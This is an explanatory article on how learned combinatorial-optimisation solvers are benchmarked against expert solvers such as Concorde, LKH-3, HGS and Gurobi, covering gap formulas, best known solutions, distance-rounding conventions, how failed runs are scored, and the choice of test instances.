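# Evaluating learned combinatorial-optimisation solvers against expert solvers: gaps, seeds and reporting standards

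## Learned solvers, expert solvers and the problems they are compared on

Combinatorial optimisation means picking the best option from a finite but enormous set. The textbook example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and others include delivery routing and factory scheduling. Specialists have worked on such problems since the 1950s. *Learning for routing* (Zhou, Lischka and colleagues, 2025) traces the first mathematical treatment of the round-trip problem to a 1954 study by George Dantzig and his co-authors. Since 2015 machine-learning researchers have trained neural networks to solve these problems, and their papers often report that the network matches or beats the specialists' best program.

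An instance is one specific problem to solve, such as a particular map of cities. An exact solver can prove its solution optimal if it has enough time. A heuristic looks for good solutions but proves nothing about them. A learned solver uses a trained model, or a program written by a language model, to make or guide its decisions. An expert solver is the strongest available program, exact or heuristic, that specialists have designed for the problem.

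### Why researchers test solvers instead of proving them good

These problems are NP-hard, a term that builds on the difference between finding an answer and checking one. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes", and P is the class of those it can quickly answer outright. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for everything in NP.

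Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, meaning that P does not equal NP, but the question was still open in late November 2026. The unqualified claim in some surveys that no computer can solve routing problems to optimality in polynomial time is true only if P does not equal NP.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as instances grow. If P and NP differ, no program can be both fast and optimal on every instance of an NP-hard problem. This does not make any particular instance unsolvable, and exact solvers have solved some very large ones to optimality.

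For some problems, a fast algorithm can be proven to always come close to the best solution. For the travelling salesman problem, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 never returns a round trip more than 50% longer than the shortest, provided that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct road. Good heuristics usually come much closer than that, but without a guarantee. Useful guarantees are rarely available for neural networks with millions of parameters, so researchers run the solver on a set of test instances and compare its solutions with the best on record. The results are evidence about instances like those in the test, and how far they apply to others is a separate question.

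### Four problems

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) asks for the shortest tour that visits each city exactly once and returns to its start. Four cities at the corners of a 3 km by 4 km rectangle have only three different tours. The tour around the edge is 14 km long, and the two that cross the middle are 16 km and 18 km. With n cities the number of tours is (n−1)!/2, which is 181,440 for ten cities and about 60 million billion for twenty.

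In the capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP), vehicles of limited capacity leave a depot, deliver the quantity of goods each customer wants, and return, and the aim is to minimise the total distance. Suppose three customers live 10, 11 and 12 km along a straight road from the depot. Each wants five crates and a van holds ten, so one customer needs a separate trip. Serving the two farthest customers together (24 km) and the nearest alone (20 km) gives 44 km, while either of the other pairings gives 46 km. The solver therefore has to decide which customers share a van as well as the order of visits, which is a large part of why the CVRP is harder than the TSP in practice.

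The other two problems are defined on graphs, which are sets of points (vertices), some of them joined by lines (edges). A maximum independent set (MIS) is the largest possible set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. For example, if there are five talks, A to E, and each overlaps in time with the next, someone who wants to hear as many as possible should pick A, C and E. Someone who starts with B and D is stuck at two, because each remaining talk clashes with one already chosen. This is a local optimum, a solution that no small addition can improve even though a better one exists. Most of the ingenuity in heuristic design goes into escaping local optima.

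The maximum cut problem is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. For example, if three people are all rivals and there are two rooms, the best division separates two of the three pairs. In the general version, each edge has a weight, and the aim is to maximise the total weight of the edges between the groups.

### What the expert solvers do

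Gurobi is a commercial exact solver for mixed integer programs, which are problems with linear costs and constraints where some variables must take whole-number values. All four problems fit that form. In the TSP, each road gets a variable that is 1 if the tour uses it and 0 if not. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* explains the method, branch-and-bound. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the much easier problem that remains. If a variable that must be a whole number comes out at, say, 5.7, the solver splits the problem in two, with the variable at 5 or less in one part and 6 or more in the other, and repeats the process on each part.

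As it runs, the solver keeps the best whole-number solution found so far and a bound, which is a cost that no solution can beat. When the solution's cost equals the bound, the solver has proved the solution optimal. Gurobi calls the distance between the two the gap, whereas papers on learned solvers mostly use the word for the distance to the best known solution. If the user stops Gurobi before its gap reaches zero, it returns a good solution without a proof of optimality, so in practice an exact solver with a time limit often serves as a heuristic.

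Concorde solves only the TSP. The University of Waterloo's *Concorde TSP Solver* page records optimal solutions for all 110 instances in the standard TSPLIB collection, the largest of which has 85,900 cities. Proofs at this scale take a lot of computation. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* page lists 231 years of processor time, spread over ten months on many machines, for a tour of 49,603 historic sites in the United States.

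The counterpart for vehicle routing is VRPSolver. Its model has a variable for each possible route. There are too many routes to list, so the solver starts with a few and repeatedly calculates which missing route would lower the cost. Pessoa, Sadykov and colleagues (2020) say in *A Generic Exact Solver for Vehicle Routing and Related Problems* that this approach can solve many instances with up to a few hundred customers. The University of Bordeaux's *VRPSolver* site also suggests using it to test heuristics, by comparing their results with its bounds and optimal solutions.

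Beyond those sizes, solvers rely on heuristics. Keld Helsgaun's LKH starts from a complete tour, removes a few edges, reconnects the pieces differently and keeps the change if the tour gets shorter. It avoids trying every reconnection by considering only a short list of promising neighbours for each city, called the candidate set (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforced Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun Algorithms for the Traveling Salesman Problems*). LKH-3 extends the program to vehicle routing by rewriting those problems as TSPs, with penalties for broken constraints. Helsgaun's heuristic tour of the world's towns and cities is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum, according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page. The optimum is unknown, so this limit comes from a lower bound that Concorde, an exact solver, computed.

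Hybrid genetic search (HGS) is a CVRP heuristic that keeps a population of solutions. It picks two parents, combines parts of their routes into a new solution, improves that by local search (small changes, repeated until none helps), and adds the result to the population. It allows overloaded vans at a penalty, so the search can pass through infeasible solutions to reach better ones. Wouda, Lan and Kool (2024), in *PyVRP*, report that local search takes 80 to 90% of the running time in their version. They built on the open-source code that Vidal (2020) released with *Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP*. Vidal also added a move to HGS that swaps two customers between routes and puts each wherever it fits best in its new route.

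AILS-II, also for the CVRP, works on one solution at a time: it removes some customers, reinserts them, runs local search and repeats. In a second phase, it restarts from solutions drawn at random from a small pool of the best ones (*AILS-II*, 2022). It is designed for large instances. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, found that HGS did better below 1,000 customers and AILS-II did better above that.

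KaMIS (Karlsruhe Maximum Independent Sets) is the open-source framework for independent sets described in *Scalable Graph Algorithms* (2019). Its main technique is kernelization, which shrinks the graph using rules that preserve at least one optimal solution. For example, a vertex with only one neighbour can always go into the set. Applied to the five talks, this rule finds A, C and E without any search. When no rule applies, the evolutionary algorithm in *Finding Near-Optimal Independent Sets at Scale* (Lamm, Sanders and colleagues, 2015) removes vertices that probably belong to a large independent set, so that the rules can apply again.

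### Families of learned solver

Most learned solvers keep the structure of a classical method and replace some hand-written rule in it with a learned one. Ba and colleagues classify 344 neural routing methods on this principle, by how each one constructs or improves a solution.

Construction solvers build a solution step by step. A network takes the map and the tour so far and gives each unvisited city a probability, and the solver moves to one of them, repeating until no city remains. The earliest neural routing solver, the Pointer Network of 2015, worked this way, and so do many later ones, using the transformer architecture behind today's language models. An early mistake stays in the tour and distorts everything after it. These solvers can also be slow, since the network runs once per city. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight problems, tested a construction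 solver called LEHD on a map of ten million cities, and after an hour LEHD had not returned a tour.

Improvement solvers start from a complete solution and change it repeatedly. The network may choose which two edges to swap, or rebuild a part of the solution that the solver has removed. NLNS, from 2020, combines two hand-written rules for removing customers with a learned rule for putting them back. These solvers generally find better solutions when given more time, so their solution quality means little without the running time.

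A third approach uses a network to score all possible edges in one pass, according to how likely each edge is to belong to a good tour. Researchers call the resulting table a heatmap. A search procedure then turns the heatmap into a tour, either greedily, by taking the highest-scoring edges that fit together, or with a longer search that uses the scores to decide which changes to try first. NeuroLKH is similar, but its network replaces the hand-written rule LKH uses to pick its candidate sets, and LKH then runs the search. With any such hybrid, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the search.

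Learning can also be used inside an exact solver. Branch-and-bound has to choose which variable to split on next, and a good choice can greatly shrink the search. In 2019, Maxime Gasse and colleagues trained a graph neural network to make that choice. The two halves of a split cover every case whichever variable the network picks, so a bad choice makes the solver slower but doesn't invalidate its proof of optimality.

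Other learned solvers are programs written by a language model, which run as ordinary code without the model. Systems such as FunSearch and ReEvo have the model propose programs, score them on sample instances, and feed the scores back for the next attempt. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one untuned prompt per problem and got algorithms that matched or beat the best existing method on almost all instances. But those problems came from inventory control, queueing and product assortment, and none is among the four above.

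### How the networks learn

In supervised training, researchers solve many instances with an expert solver such as LKH-3 or Concorde, then train the network to reproduce the choices in those solutions, for example which city to visit next. This uses data efficiently, but the quality of the expert's solutions limits the network. Ba and colleagues write that a solver trained this way is unlikely to surpass the expert it imitates. If the expert's solutions are optimal, the network can at best match them. When they are merely good, the training data doesn't show where the expert went wrong, and the network adds errors of its own.

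That ceiling limits solution quality, not speed. A network trained to copy solutions that LKH-3 takes an hour to find could still be useful if it finds nearly as good ones in a second. Adding a search procedure to the network can also get past the ceiling, as can having the network rework its own solutions and then training it on the improved versions. The solver SIL uses the second method, which makes the expert's solutions much less necessary.

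Reinforcement learning trains a network without example solutions from an expert solver. The network builds a tour, the only feedback is the tour's length, and training raises the probability of the choices that led to shorter tours. The network isn't limited to an expert's level, so in principle it can outperform any known method. However, when a tour takes a thousand choices to build, its length gives little information about which of them were good, and storing all those steps during training takes a lot of memory.

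However the network was trained, a claim that it matches or beats an expert solver should state how good its solutions are, how quickly it found them, which instances it was tested on and which solver it was compared with. Ba and colleagues ran neural TSP solvers on maps of uniformly scattered cities, and all the construction solvers in the test beat nearest neighbour, a crude rule that always goes to the closest unvisited city. On a varied collection of benchmark maps, many neural solvers lost to crude rules of this kind. A paper could correctly report either result as its main finding.

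## Measuring solution quality: the gap and the best known solution

Papers usually measure solution quality against the best known solution (BKS), the best one anyone has recorded for the instance, which may or may not be optimal. The gap is the difference between the objective values of the solver's solution and the BKS, as a percentage. Papers use different formulas for the gap, take the reference solution from different sources and handle instances the solver failed on differently, and each of these choices can change which solver looks better.

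### Four formulas

Let c be the cost of the solver's solution and c* the cost of the reference. The relative gap is

(c − c*) / c*

If the best known tour is 100 km long, a tour of 110 km has a relative gap of 10% and a tour of 500 km has one of 400%. Most routing papers calculate the gap this way. Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo (2021), in *Guidelines for the Computational Testing of Machine Learning approaches to Vehicle Routing*, use the average cost over several runs instead of the cost of a single solution.

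The primal gap divides by whichever of the two costs is larger:

|c − c*| / max(|c|, |c*|)

The 110 km tour now has a gap of 10/110, or 9.1%, and the 500 km tour a gap of 400/500, or 80%. The primal gap of any tour is below 100%, so 100% can be reserved for failures. Feng and colleagues use this formula in the FrontierCO benchmark.

When a solution is no better than the reference, a relative gap of r (as a fraction) corresponds to a primal gap of r/(1 + r), and a primal gap of p corresponds to a relative gap of p/(1 − p).

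| Relative gap | Primal gap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 400% | 80% |

The choice between relative and primal gap hardly matters for good solvers but matters a lot for bad ones. One gap can be converted to the other only for individual instances, not for averages. If a solver has relative gaps of 10% and 400% on two instances, its average relative gap is 205%. Its primal gaps average 44.5%, and converting that average back gives about 80%. The 77% that Feng and colleagues report for LEHD on their hard TSP instances is an average of primal gaps, so it can't be converted into an average relative gap.

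Maximum cut and maximum independent set are maximisation problems, so the gap is (v* − v)/v*, where v is the solver's value and v* is the best known value. The two formulas agree here because v* is the larger number. Papers on maximum cut often report the approximation ratio, v/v*, instead. A cut of weight 950 against a best known cut of 1,000 has a ratio of 0.95 and a gap of 5%. Ratios make good solvers look more similar than they are. For example, 0.998 and 0.999 seem almost the same, but the first solver's gap is twice as large.

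Theorists use the same term for a guarantee like the one Christofides proved for the travelling salesman problem. Michel Goemans and David Williamson's 1995 algorithm returns, on average over its random choices, a cut of at least 0.878 times the optimum on any graph without negative weights. A ratio of 0.95 measured on some test graphs is higher, but it doesn't guarantee that ratio on other graphs.

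These formulas give the distance to the optimum only if the reference is optimal. If it isn't, a paper can also report the gap to a bound b proved by an exact solver, which is (c − b)/b. Suppose the unknown optimum is 100, the BKS has an objective value of 101, an exact solver has proved a bound of 98, and the solver under test finds 103. Its gap to the BKS is 2.0%, its gap to the bound is 5.1%, and its true distance from the optimum is 3%. (Gurobi divides by c instead of b, which gives a gap to the bound of 4.9%.) The true gap always lies between the other two, because the optimum lies between the bound and the BKS, so reporting both gives readers a range for it.

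### Averaging over instances

A results table usually has one number per solver for a whole set of instances. This number is either the average of the gaps on the individual instances or the gap between the solver's average cost and the average reference cost.

Accorsi and colleagues reprint results for Google's OR-Tools, a general-purpose routing package, on five CVRP instances with 100 to 1,000 customers. The gaps are 1.40%, 1.50%, 0.86%, 4.12% and 7.91%, which average 3.2%. Averaging the costs before computing the gap gives 4.4% instead, because the two largest instances, where OR-Tools does worst, make up almost three quarters of the total cost.

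Choosing between the average gap and the gap between average costs can reverse a ranking. Suppose one instance has a BKS of 100 and another has a BKS of 10,000. Solver A finds solutions with costs of 110 and 10,000, and solver B finds solutions with costs of 100 and 10,200. The average gap is 5% for A and 1% for B, so B looks better. The gap between average costs is 0.1% for A and 2.0% for B, so A looks better.

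Both methods are valid. A company that pays for every kilometre its vans drive cares about total cost. A researcher who wants to know how a solver does on a typical instance should average the gaps, because otherwise the largest instances will dominate the result. The two figures are nearly equal when all the instances have the same size and come from the same random generator, as in many papers on neural solvers. They differ more on a mixed collection, where readers can't tell which figure a paper reports unless it states its method.

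### Where best known solutions come from

For smaller instances, the best known solution (BKS) is often a proven optimum. *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (Queiroga, Martinelli et al., 2026) reports that this is true for 61 of the 100 instances in the X set, the main CVRP benchmark. Many strong programs have run for a long time on the other 39, and nobody has improved the BKS for any X instance since June 2021. Most researchers think that nearly all of these 39 solutions are also optimal and that the rest are within 0.01% of the optimum. A gap measured against the BKS on the X set is therefore very close to the true gap from the optimum.

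A new benchmark has no such history. Queiroga and colleagues also introduced the XL set, 100 instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. To get starting references, they ran eight heuristics 60 times each on every instance, with two hours per run, and kept the best solution. In January 2026, CVRPLib, the public repository that hosts these benchmarks, opened a 30-day competition to improve them. Teams submitted 1,932 improvements, which replaced the starting solution on all but one instance. The largest total improvement was 0.419%, on an instance with 9,570 customers, and the average was 0.085%.

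A 0.085% improvement in the reference solutions matters little for a neural solver with a 5% gap, but it is larger than the gap being measured for the best heuristics. AILS-II had an average gap of 0.07% to the starting references, and the same solutions would have a gap of roughly 0.15% to the final ones. The gap of FILO2, another heuristic for large instances, would rise from 0.21% to about 0.3%. AILS-II would still lead by the same margin in percentage points, but its gap would be about half of FILO2's instead of a third.

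A gap therefore depends on when it was computed. PyVRP's *Benchmarks* page, which tracks versions of that open-source solver, gives gaps to the best solutions known at the time of each test. For vehicle routing with backhauls (vans that also collect goods on the way home), the gap was 0.40% in June 2024 and 0.60% in November. A reader can't tell from the two percentages whether the software got worse or the references got better. Publishing the solution costs along with the gaps would let anyone recompute the gaps later. Ba and colleagues took their CVRP reference costs from the instance files. Costs stored there are easy to find, but a downloaded file doesn't change when someone finds a better solution.

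Some published best known costs are wrong. Uchoa, Pecin and colleagues (2014), in *New Benchmark Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem*, describe the instance tai150c, for which several repositories listed a best cost of 2341.84. Other papers copied the figure. An exact solver later proved that the optimum is 2358.66, so the listed cost is impossible. Measured against it, an optimal solution would have had a gap of 0.7%.

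Another record, for instance pr32, had a total distance of 36,919 and appeared to use ten routes. That instance limits each route to 3,600 units, so ten routes can cover at most 36,000. This error is a good reason to publish the routes as well as their cost. In the XL competition, CVRPLib's platform automatically checked that every solution satisfied the constraints and matched its stated cost.

### Negative gaps

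A solver that finds a better solution than the reference has a negative relative gap, which can be real progress. In *Heuristic Solution of Large-Scale CVRPs*, Accorsi and Vigo report gaps of −0.03% and −0.04% on two X instances and list the new solutions. On the first, they lowered the record from 73,331 to 73,311. Genuine records on a well-studied benchmark are typically like these, with tiny improvements on a few instances and new objective values that the authors can state.

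A negative gap of 1% or more on such a benchmark is suspicious. It probably means that the reference is out of date or comes from a weak solver, that the solution breaks a constraint, or that the researcher computed its cost by a different rule from the one used for the reference.

The primal gap uses an absolute value, so it can't be negative, and a solution that beats the BKS is scored as if it were worse. In a minimisation problem where the BKS has an objective value of 100, a solution of value 98 gets a gap of |98 − 100|/100, or 2%, and so does a solution of value 102.04. The evaluator has to notice that 98 is better, make it the new reference and recompute every solver's gap.

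### Different rules for the same map

Many benchmark files list the coordinates of the cities and leave the distances to be computed. The TSPLIB convention is to round every distance to the nearest whole number, but other researchers keep the decimals. Uchoa and colleagues list the same 100 customers under both conventions. The optimum is 815 with rounding (instance E-n101-k8) and 826.14 without it (instance CMT3). Both optimal solutions use eight routes, so rounding accounts for the whole difference.

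A solver that finds the optimal solution to CMT3 will appear to have a gap of 1.4% if the researcher uses the wrong reference value. The opposite mistake gives a gap of −1.3%, which falsely suggests that the solver beat the best known solution.

The rounding errors often don't cancel out, because the solver tends to choose edges that round down, such as one of length 7.4 that counts as 7. The optimal routes for E-n101-k8 have 108 edges with an average length of about 7.5, so an error of up to half a unit per edge is large. The effect shrinks on larger grids. In X-n101-k25, which has the same number of customers, the edges average more than 200 units, so rounding can't change much. Rounding can also raise the optimum, as in M-n101-k10, whose optimum is 820 with rounding and 819.56 without.

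Neural solvers are especially prone to this error. They usually work with cities in a unit square, as in *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024), a study of TSP solvers that combine a heatmap with a search. They compute distances there as decimals, so comparing their results with a whole-number BKS requires taking the order of visits from the network and recomputing the length from the original coordinates by the benchmark's rule. Simply scaling the network's tour length back up gives a false gap.

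Objectives can also differ. The *800 customers* page from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, lists the best known solutions to delivery problems in which customers set time windows. These solutions minimise the number of vehicles first and distance second, and distances are computed in double precision. Exact solvers usually minimise distance alone and round the distances, and SINTEF warns that the results are not directly comparable. A solution that uses one more vehicle but covers less distance could have a negative gap to SINTEF's best known solution, even though it is worse under SINTEF's objective.

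In FrontierCO, Feng and colleagues dropped the route-length limit from eight of their twenty easy CVRP instances but kept the BKS from CVRPLib, whose solutions had to obey it. Removing a constraint can only lower the optimum or leave it unchanged, so the reference may be beatable on these eight instances. The effect is probably small. The average primal gap of HGS over the twenty instances is 0.11%, and even if all of that came from these eight, their average gap would be below 0.3%. Still, because the primal gap uses an absolute value, a solver that beat the reference by using longer routes would have been scored as if its solution were worse.

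### Scoring a solver against itself

Sometimes the reference comes from one of the solvers in the comparison. That solver's gap then measures something other than its quality.

FrontierCO includes the minimum dominating set problem, where the goal is to find the smallest set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in the set. The instances came from a 2025 competition and had no published best solutions, so Feng and colleagues ran Gurobi on each for two hours and used the result as the reference. They then scored Gurobi with a one-hour limit against these references. Its average gap was 0.00% on the easy set and 0.63% on the hard set.

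The 0.00% means that the second hour found nothing noticeably better than the first, but it doesn't show that Gurobi's solutions were optimal. Gurobi used its full hour on every instance, and Feng and colleagues had chosen the instances with the widest distance between Gurobi's solution and its proven bound after an hour. The 0.63% seems to come from a single instance. Over twenty instances, a mean of 0.63% and a standard deviation of 2.74% are almost exactly what you get if the second hour improved one solution by about 12.6% and left the other nineteen unchanged.

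In facility location, the task is to choose which depots to open and which customers each one serves. Gurobi's gap on the easy set is also 0.00%, but here Gurobi solved every instance to proven optimality, whereas the zero in the other table follows from using Gurobi's own solutions as the reference. For the hard instances, the references again came from two-hour Gurobi runs, and Gurobi's gap after one hour is 0.01%.

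This was reasonable, since the solutions in the literature were worse than Gurobi's. It also does little harm to the main comparison. If two solvers are measured against the same reference on an instance, the one with the better solution has the smaller relative gap whatever the reference is. The best learned solver on the hard facility location set is 7.4% from the reference and Gurobi is 0.01% from it, and a better reference would not reverse that order. However, a reader can't conclude that Gurobi is within 0.01% of the optimum. Gurobi's lower bounds would have been the right thing to report for that.

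The same caution applies to AILS-II on the XL set. It found 93 of the 100 starting reference solutions itself, so its 0.07% gap is mostly the difference between its average run and the best of its own 60 runs.

Papers on neural solvers often use LKH-3 tours as the reference. Ba and colleagues did this in an experiment on random maps, where LKH-3 scores 0.000% at every size because it is compared with its own tours. In the same survey, on public benchmark maps of 10,000 to 100,000 cities with independent references, LKH-3's gap was 0.08%, still far smaller than those of the neural solvers. *Beyond the Heatmap* uses optimal tours from Concorde for 500 and 1,000 cities and LKH-3 tours for 10,000, but calls all the resulting figures the "optimality gap". At 10,000 cities, the figures are gaps to LKH-3's tours, which may not be optimal.

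### Instances the solver failed on

A solver can fail by running out of memory, by running out of time before it has any solution, or by returning a solution that breaks a constraint. The last kind is the most misleading, because an infeasible solution still has a cost, often a very low one. Overloaded vans, for example, need fewer trips, so a script that only adds up distances can report a negative gap. Researchers therefore have to check feasibility before computing the gap, and then decide how to count failures in the average.

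Ba and colleagues leave failures out of the average and report the number of solved instances next to it. They count a run as a failure if it runs out of memory, takes more than ten hours on an instance, or ends with a gap above 100%. Feng and colleagues assign every failure a primal gap of 100% and mark the result with an asterisk.

The choice matters a great deal for two of the solvers in the survey by Ba and colleagues. GFACS builds many random tours, using a network to score which edges to prefer, and improves them by local search. The version of SIL tested starts from a complete tour and uses its network to rebuild pieces of it for 1,000 steps. SIL solved all 228 TSP test instances with an average gap of 2.47%. GFACS is slightly better by the averages alone, with a gap of 2.38%, but it solved only 152 of the instances.

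GFACS's average gap of 2.38% leaves out the 76 instances it failed on, including all 50 of the largest maps, with 10,000 cities or more. SIL's average includes these maps, which were the hardest instances and where its gap was 4.55%. If each failure counts as a 100% gap, GFACS's average becomes (152 × 2.38 + 76 × 100)/228, or 34.9%.

Failures contribute 33.3 of the 34.9 points, so that number mostly measures the failure rate. It also depends on the penalty chosen. Relative gaps can exceed 100%, and a penalty of 200% per failure would give 68%. Primal gaps cannot exceed 100%, so a 100% penalty is less arbitrary for them.

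A fairer comparison uses only the 152 instances that both solvers finished. The survey doesn't give SIL's average on those instances, but its other figures give an upper limit. Both solvers finished all 69 small maps, where SIL averages 0.80% and GFACS 0.72%. SIL averages 2.58% on the 109 medium maps, of which GFACS finished 83. In the worst case for SIL, its gap is zero on the 26 maps that GFACS did not finish, and its average on the other 83 is 3.39%, against 3.76% for GFACS. SIL therefore averages at most 2.21% over all 152 instances.

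| | GFACS with local search | SIL, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Instances solved | 152 of 228 | 228 of 228 |
| Average gap, failures left out | 2.38% | 2.47% |
| Average gap, failures as 100% | 34.9% | 2.47% |
| Average gap on the 152 that GFACS solved | 2.38% | at most 2.21% |

So SIL was better on the instances that both solved, and it solved 76 more. The plain averages ranked the two differently only because they left out the failures.

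Leaving failed instances out of the average gap can make a solver that fails more often look better. Ba and colleagues tested several trained versions of a solver called NeuOpt. The version trained on maps of 100 cities has an average gap of 12.44% over the 36 instances it solved, while the one trained on 200 cities has an average gap of 19.90% over 46. Ba and colleagues therefore chose between versions by the number of solved instances first and the average gap second. They also count any gap above 100% as a failure, so if a solver's gap on one instance worsens from 99% to 101%, that instance is excluded and the solver's average improves.

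Scoring failures as 100% removes that incentive, but it makes the average hard to interpret. DeepACO, a relative of GFACS, has an average primal gap of 27.69% on FrontierCO's ten hard CVRP instances, with a standard deviation of 36.18%. Failing on two instances and having a gap of about 9.6% on the other eight would produce these figures. A solver with a gap of 27.69% on every instance would have the same average without failing on any of them.

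If a paper can use only one of the two conventions, leaving failures out of the average and reporting how many there were is probably better, because readers can then work out the other figure, whereas the reverse is usually impossible. The count has to appear beside the average, but it is the first thing people drop when they quote the result elsewhere.

When a single number is unavoidable, the median is a decent alternative. It is the middle result when the instances are ranked from best to worst, with every failure ranked below any solution. As long as the solver finishes more than half of the instances, the median doesn't depend on any penalty. GFACS solves two thirds, so it would meet this condition. But the median would lose most of the information about its failures, since a solver that fails on a third of the instances can have the same median as one that never fails.

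## Choosing the test instances

Most papers on learned routing solvers generate their own test instances, nearly always in the same way.

### Random cities in a square

To make a TSP instance, researchers draw each city's two coordinates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For the CVRP they also draw each customer's demand, usually a whole number from 1 to 9, and give every vehicle the same capacity. They train the network on about a million of these instances, often with 100 cities each, and test it on new ones from the same generator, often of the same size.

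A solver's training distribution is the kind of instance it trains on. Distribution shift occurs when the test instances are of a different kind. The usual set-up tests a solver on the same kind of instance it trained on, so it can't show how much the solver depends on the layout and size of its training maps.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?*, measured this dependence. They trained POMO, a construction solver, on three kinds of 100-city map and tested each version on uniformly scattered cities. The gap was 0.13% after training on uniform maps, 0.24% after training on an equal mixture of uniform and clustered maps, and 0.92% after training on clustered maps alone. A mismatch in map size mattered far more for DACT, an improvement solver. On uniform 100-city maps, its gap was 0.66% after training on maps of that size and 27.5% after training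 on 50-city maps.

Size matters partly because it changes the distances between neighbouring cities. Among 100 cities scattered over the unit square, a city's nearest neighbour is about 0.05 away on average, compared with about 0.005 among 10,000 cities. A network trained on the smaller maps has had very few examples of distances that short.

Expert solvers can also suffer from distribution shift if their parameters were tuned on sample instances. Liu and colleagues ran several solvers ten times on each of 30 library maps with 1,000 to 10,000 cities. LKH with its default settings found the best known tour in 117 of the 300 runs. After automatic tuning on a mixture of generated maps, it found the best known tour in 75. NeuroLKH, which was trained on the same mixture, found it in 153.

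The usual set-up also makes papers hard to compare. Many researchers train a separate network for each instance size but list all the results in one row. Ba and colleagues object that readers then can't tell whether one model handles every size or each size has its own. Feng and colleagues point out that when every group generates its own test set, the instances depend on details such as the random seed and the Python version. *ML4CO-Bench-101* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with 65 shared datasets covering seven problems.

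### Public libraries

The alternative is to use published instances. TSPLIB, the oldest of the main libraries, draws on industry and geography. *Lifelong Learner* (2025) gives the examples of pcb3038, a drilling problem with 3,038 points, and ali535, a set of 535 airports around the globe. Other TSP collections come from national maps and chip designs. The DIMACS challenges, a series of algorithm competitions, added generated maps with up to ten million cities.

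The main library for vehicle routing is CVRPLib. Uchoa and colleagues designed its X set because the older sets had become too easy, or were too artificial or too similar. According to CVRPLib, the 100 instances vary in depot position (central, corner or random), customer layout (scattered, clustered or mixed), demand pattern (seven types) and route length. They are still generated, but they vary far more than instances with customers placed uniformly at random in a square.

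The X set varies both layout and size, with 100 to 1,000 customers per instance. *XML100 Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* describes a companion set of 10,000 instances that all have 100 customers. They cover 378 combinations of depot position, customer layout, demand and route size. This set can test how a network trained on uniform 100-customer instances handles changes in these factors when the number of customers stays the same.

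Most library instances used in this field have straight-line distances, but real journeys are often longer in one direction than in the other. Feng and colleagues ran a small test of RRNCO, a network designed for such asymmetric problems. Its average gap was 1.4% on 31 instances with 131 cities and 15.5% on 33 instances with 323 to 932 cities, where LKH-3's gap was 0.08%.

### Two broad evaluations from 2026

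FrontierCO's eight problems also include the p-median problem (choose a fixed number of sites and assign customers to them), job-shop scheduling (order jobs on machines so that the last one finishes as early as possible) and the Steiner tree problem (connect certain points of a graph using edges with the smallest total weight).

| Problem | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| TSP | 29 maps, 1,002 to 18,512 cities | 19 maps, 10,000 to 10 million cities |
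| CVRP | 20 instances, 200 to 483 customers | 10 instances, 3,000 to 30,000 customers |
| Maximum independent set | 36 graphs, 1,404 to 8 million vertices | 16 graphs, 1,150 to 4,000 vertices |
| Minimum dominating set | 20 graphs, 2,671 to 675,952 vertices | 20 graphs, 1.1 to 4.3 million vertices |
| Facility location | 20 instances, 1,000 depots | 30 instances, 2,000 depots |
| p-median | 31 instances, 100 to 4,461 sites | 12 instances, 10,510 to 498,378 sites |
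| Job-shop scheduling | 60 instances, 10 to 20 machines | 20 instances, 20 to 60 machines |
| Steiner tree | 23 graphs, 7,565 to 71,184 vertices | 50 graphs, 64 to 4,096 vertices |

The easy sets contain once-challenging instances that specialist programs can now solve well, often to within 1% in an hour. The hard sets contain open or very demanding instances. Larger instances are not necessarily harder. The independent set graph with 8 million vertices is in the easy set, and no graph in the hard set has more than 4,000. Every solver had up to an hour per instance. For the routing networks, Feng and colleagues used the original researchers' published models without retraining them.

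The survey by Ba and colleagues covers only routing but uses more instances. Its 228 TSP instances are 81 from TSPLIB, 98 chip designs, 27 national maps and 22 clustered instances from DIMACS, all with at most 100,000 cities. Its 110 CVRP instances are the X set plus ten large ones from Belgium. The survey tests one published model of each learned solver on all sizes. At every step the network takes the highest-scoring option (greedy inference), with no beam search and no extra local search unless the method depends on it. Improvement solvers run for the largest number of iterations in their original settings.

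Greedy inference makes the networks easier to compare with one another, but many of their designers meant them to run with a search on top, so these results understate what a user could get. Where a method had several published models, Ba and colleagues reported the one that did best on the test instances, which favours the learned solvers because a user with a new instance couldn't choose that way.

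The averages also depend on the mix of sizes. Of the 110 CVRP instances, 99 have fewer than 1,000 customers, so the overall CVRP average gives almost no information about large problems. The results for each size range are more useful.

### How much one solver's gap changed

A solver's gap can depend heavily on the test set. *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports an average TSP gap of 0.72% for its construction solver, LEHD, on 128 uniform maps with 1,000 cities. LEHD reached that gap after 1,000 rounds of rebuilding a random part of the tour and keeping any improvement. In FrontierCO, its average gap was 10.2% on the easy TSP maps and 76.8% on the hard ones. The 76.8% average counts failures as 100% gaps, so it doesn't measure how long a typical LEHD tour was.

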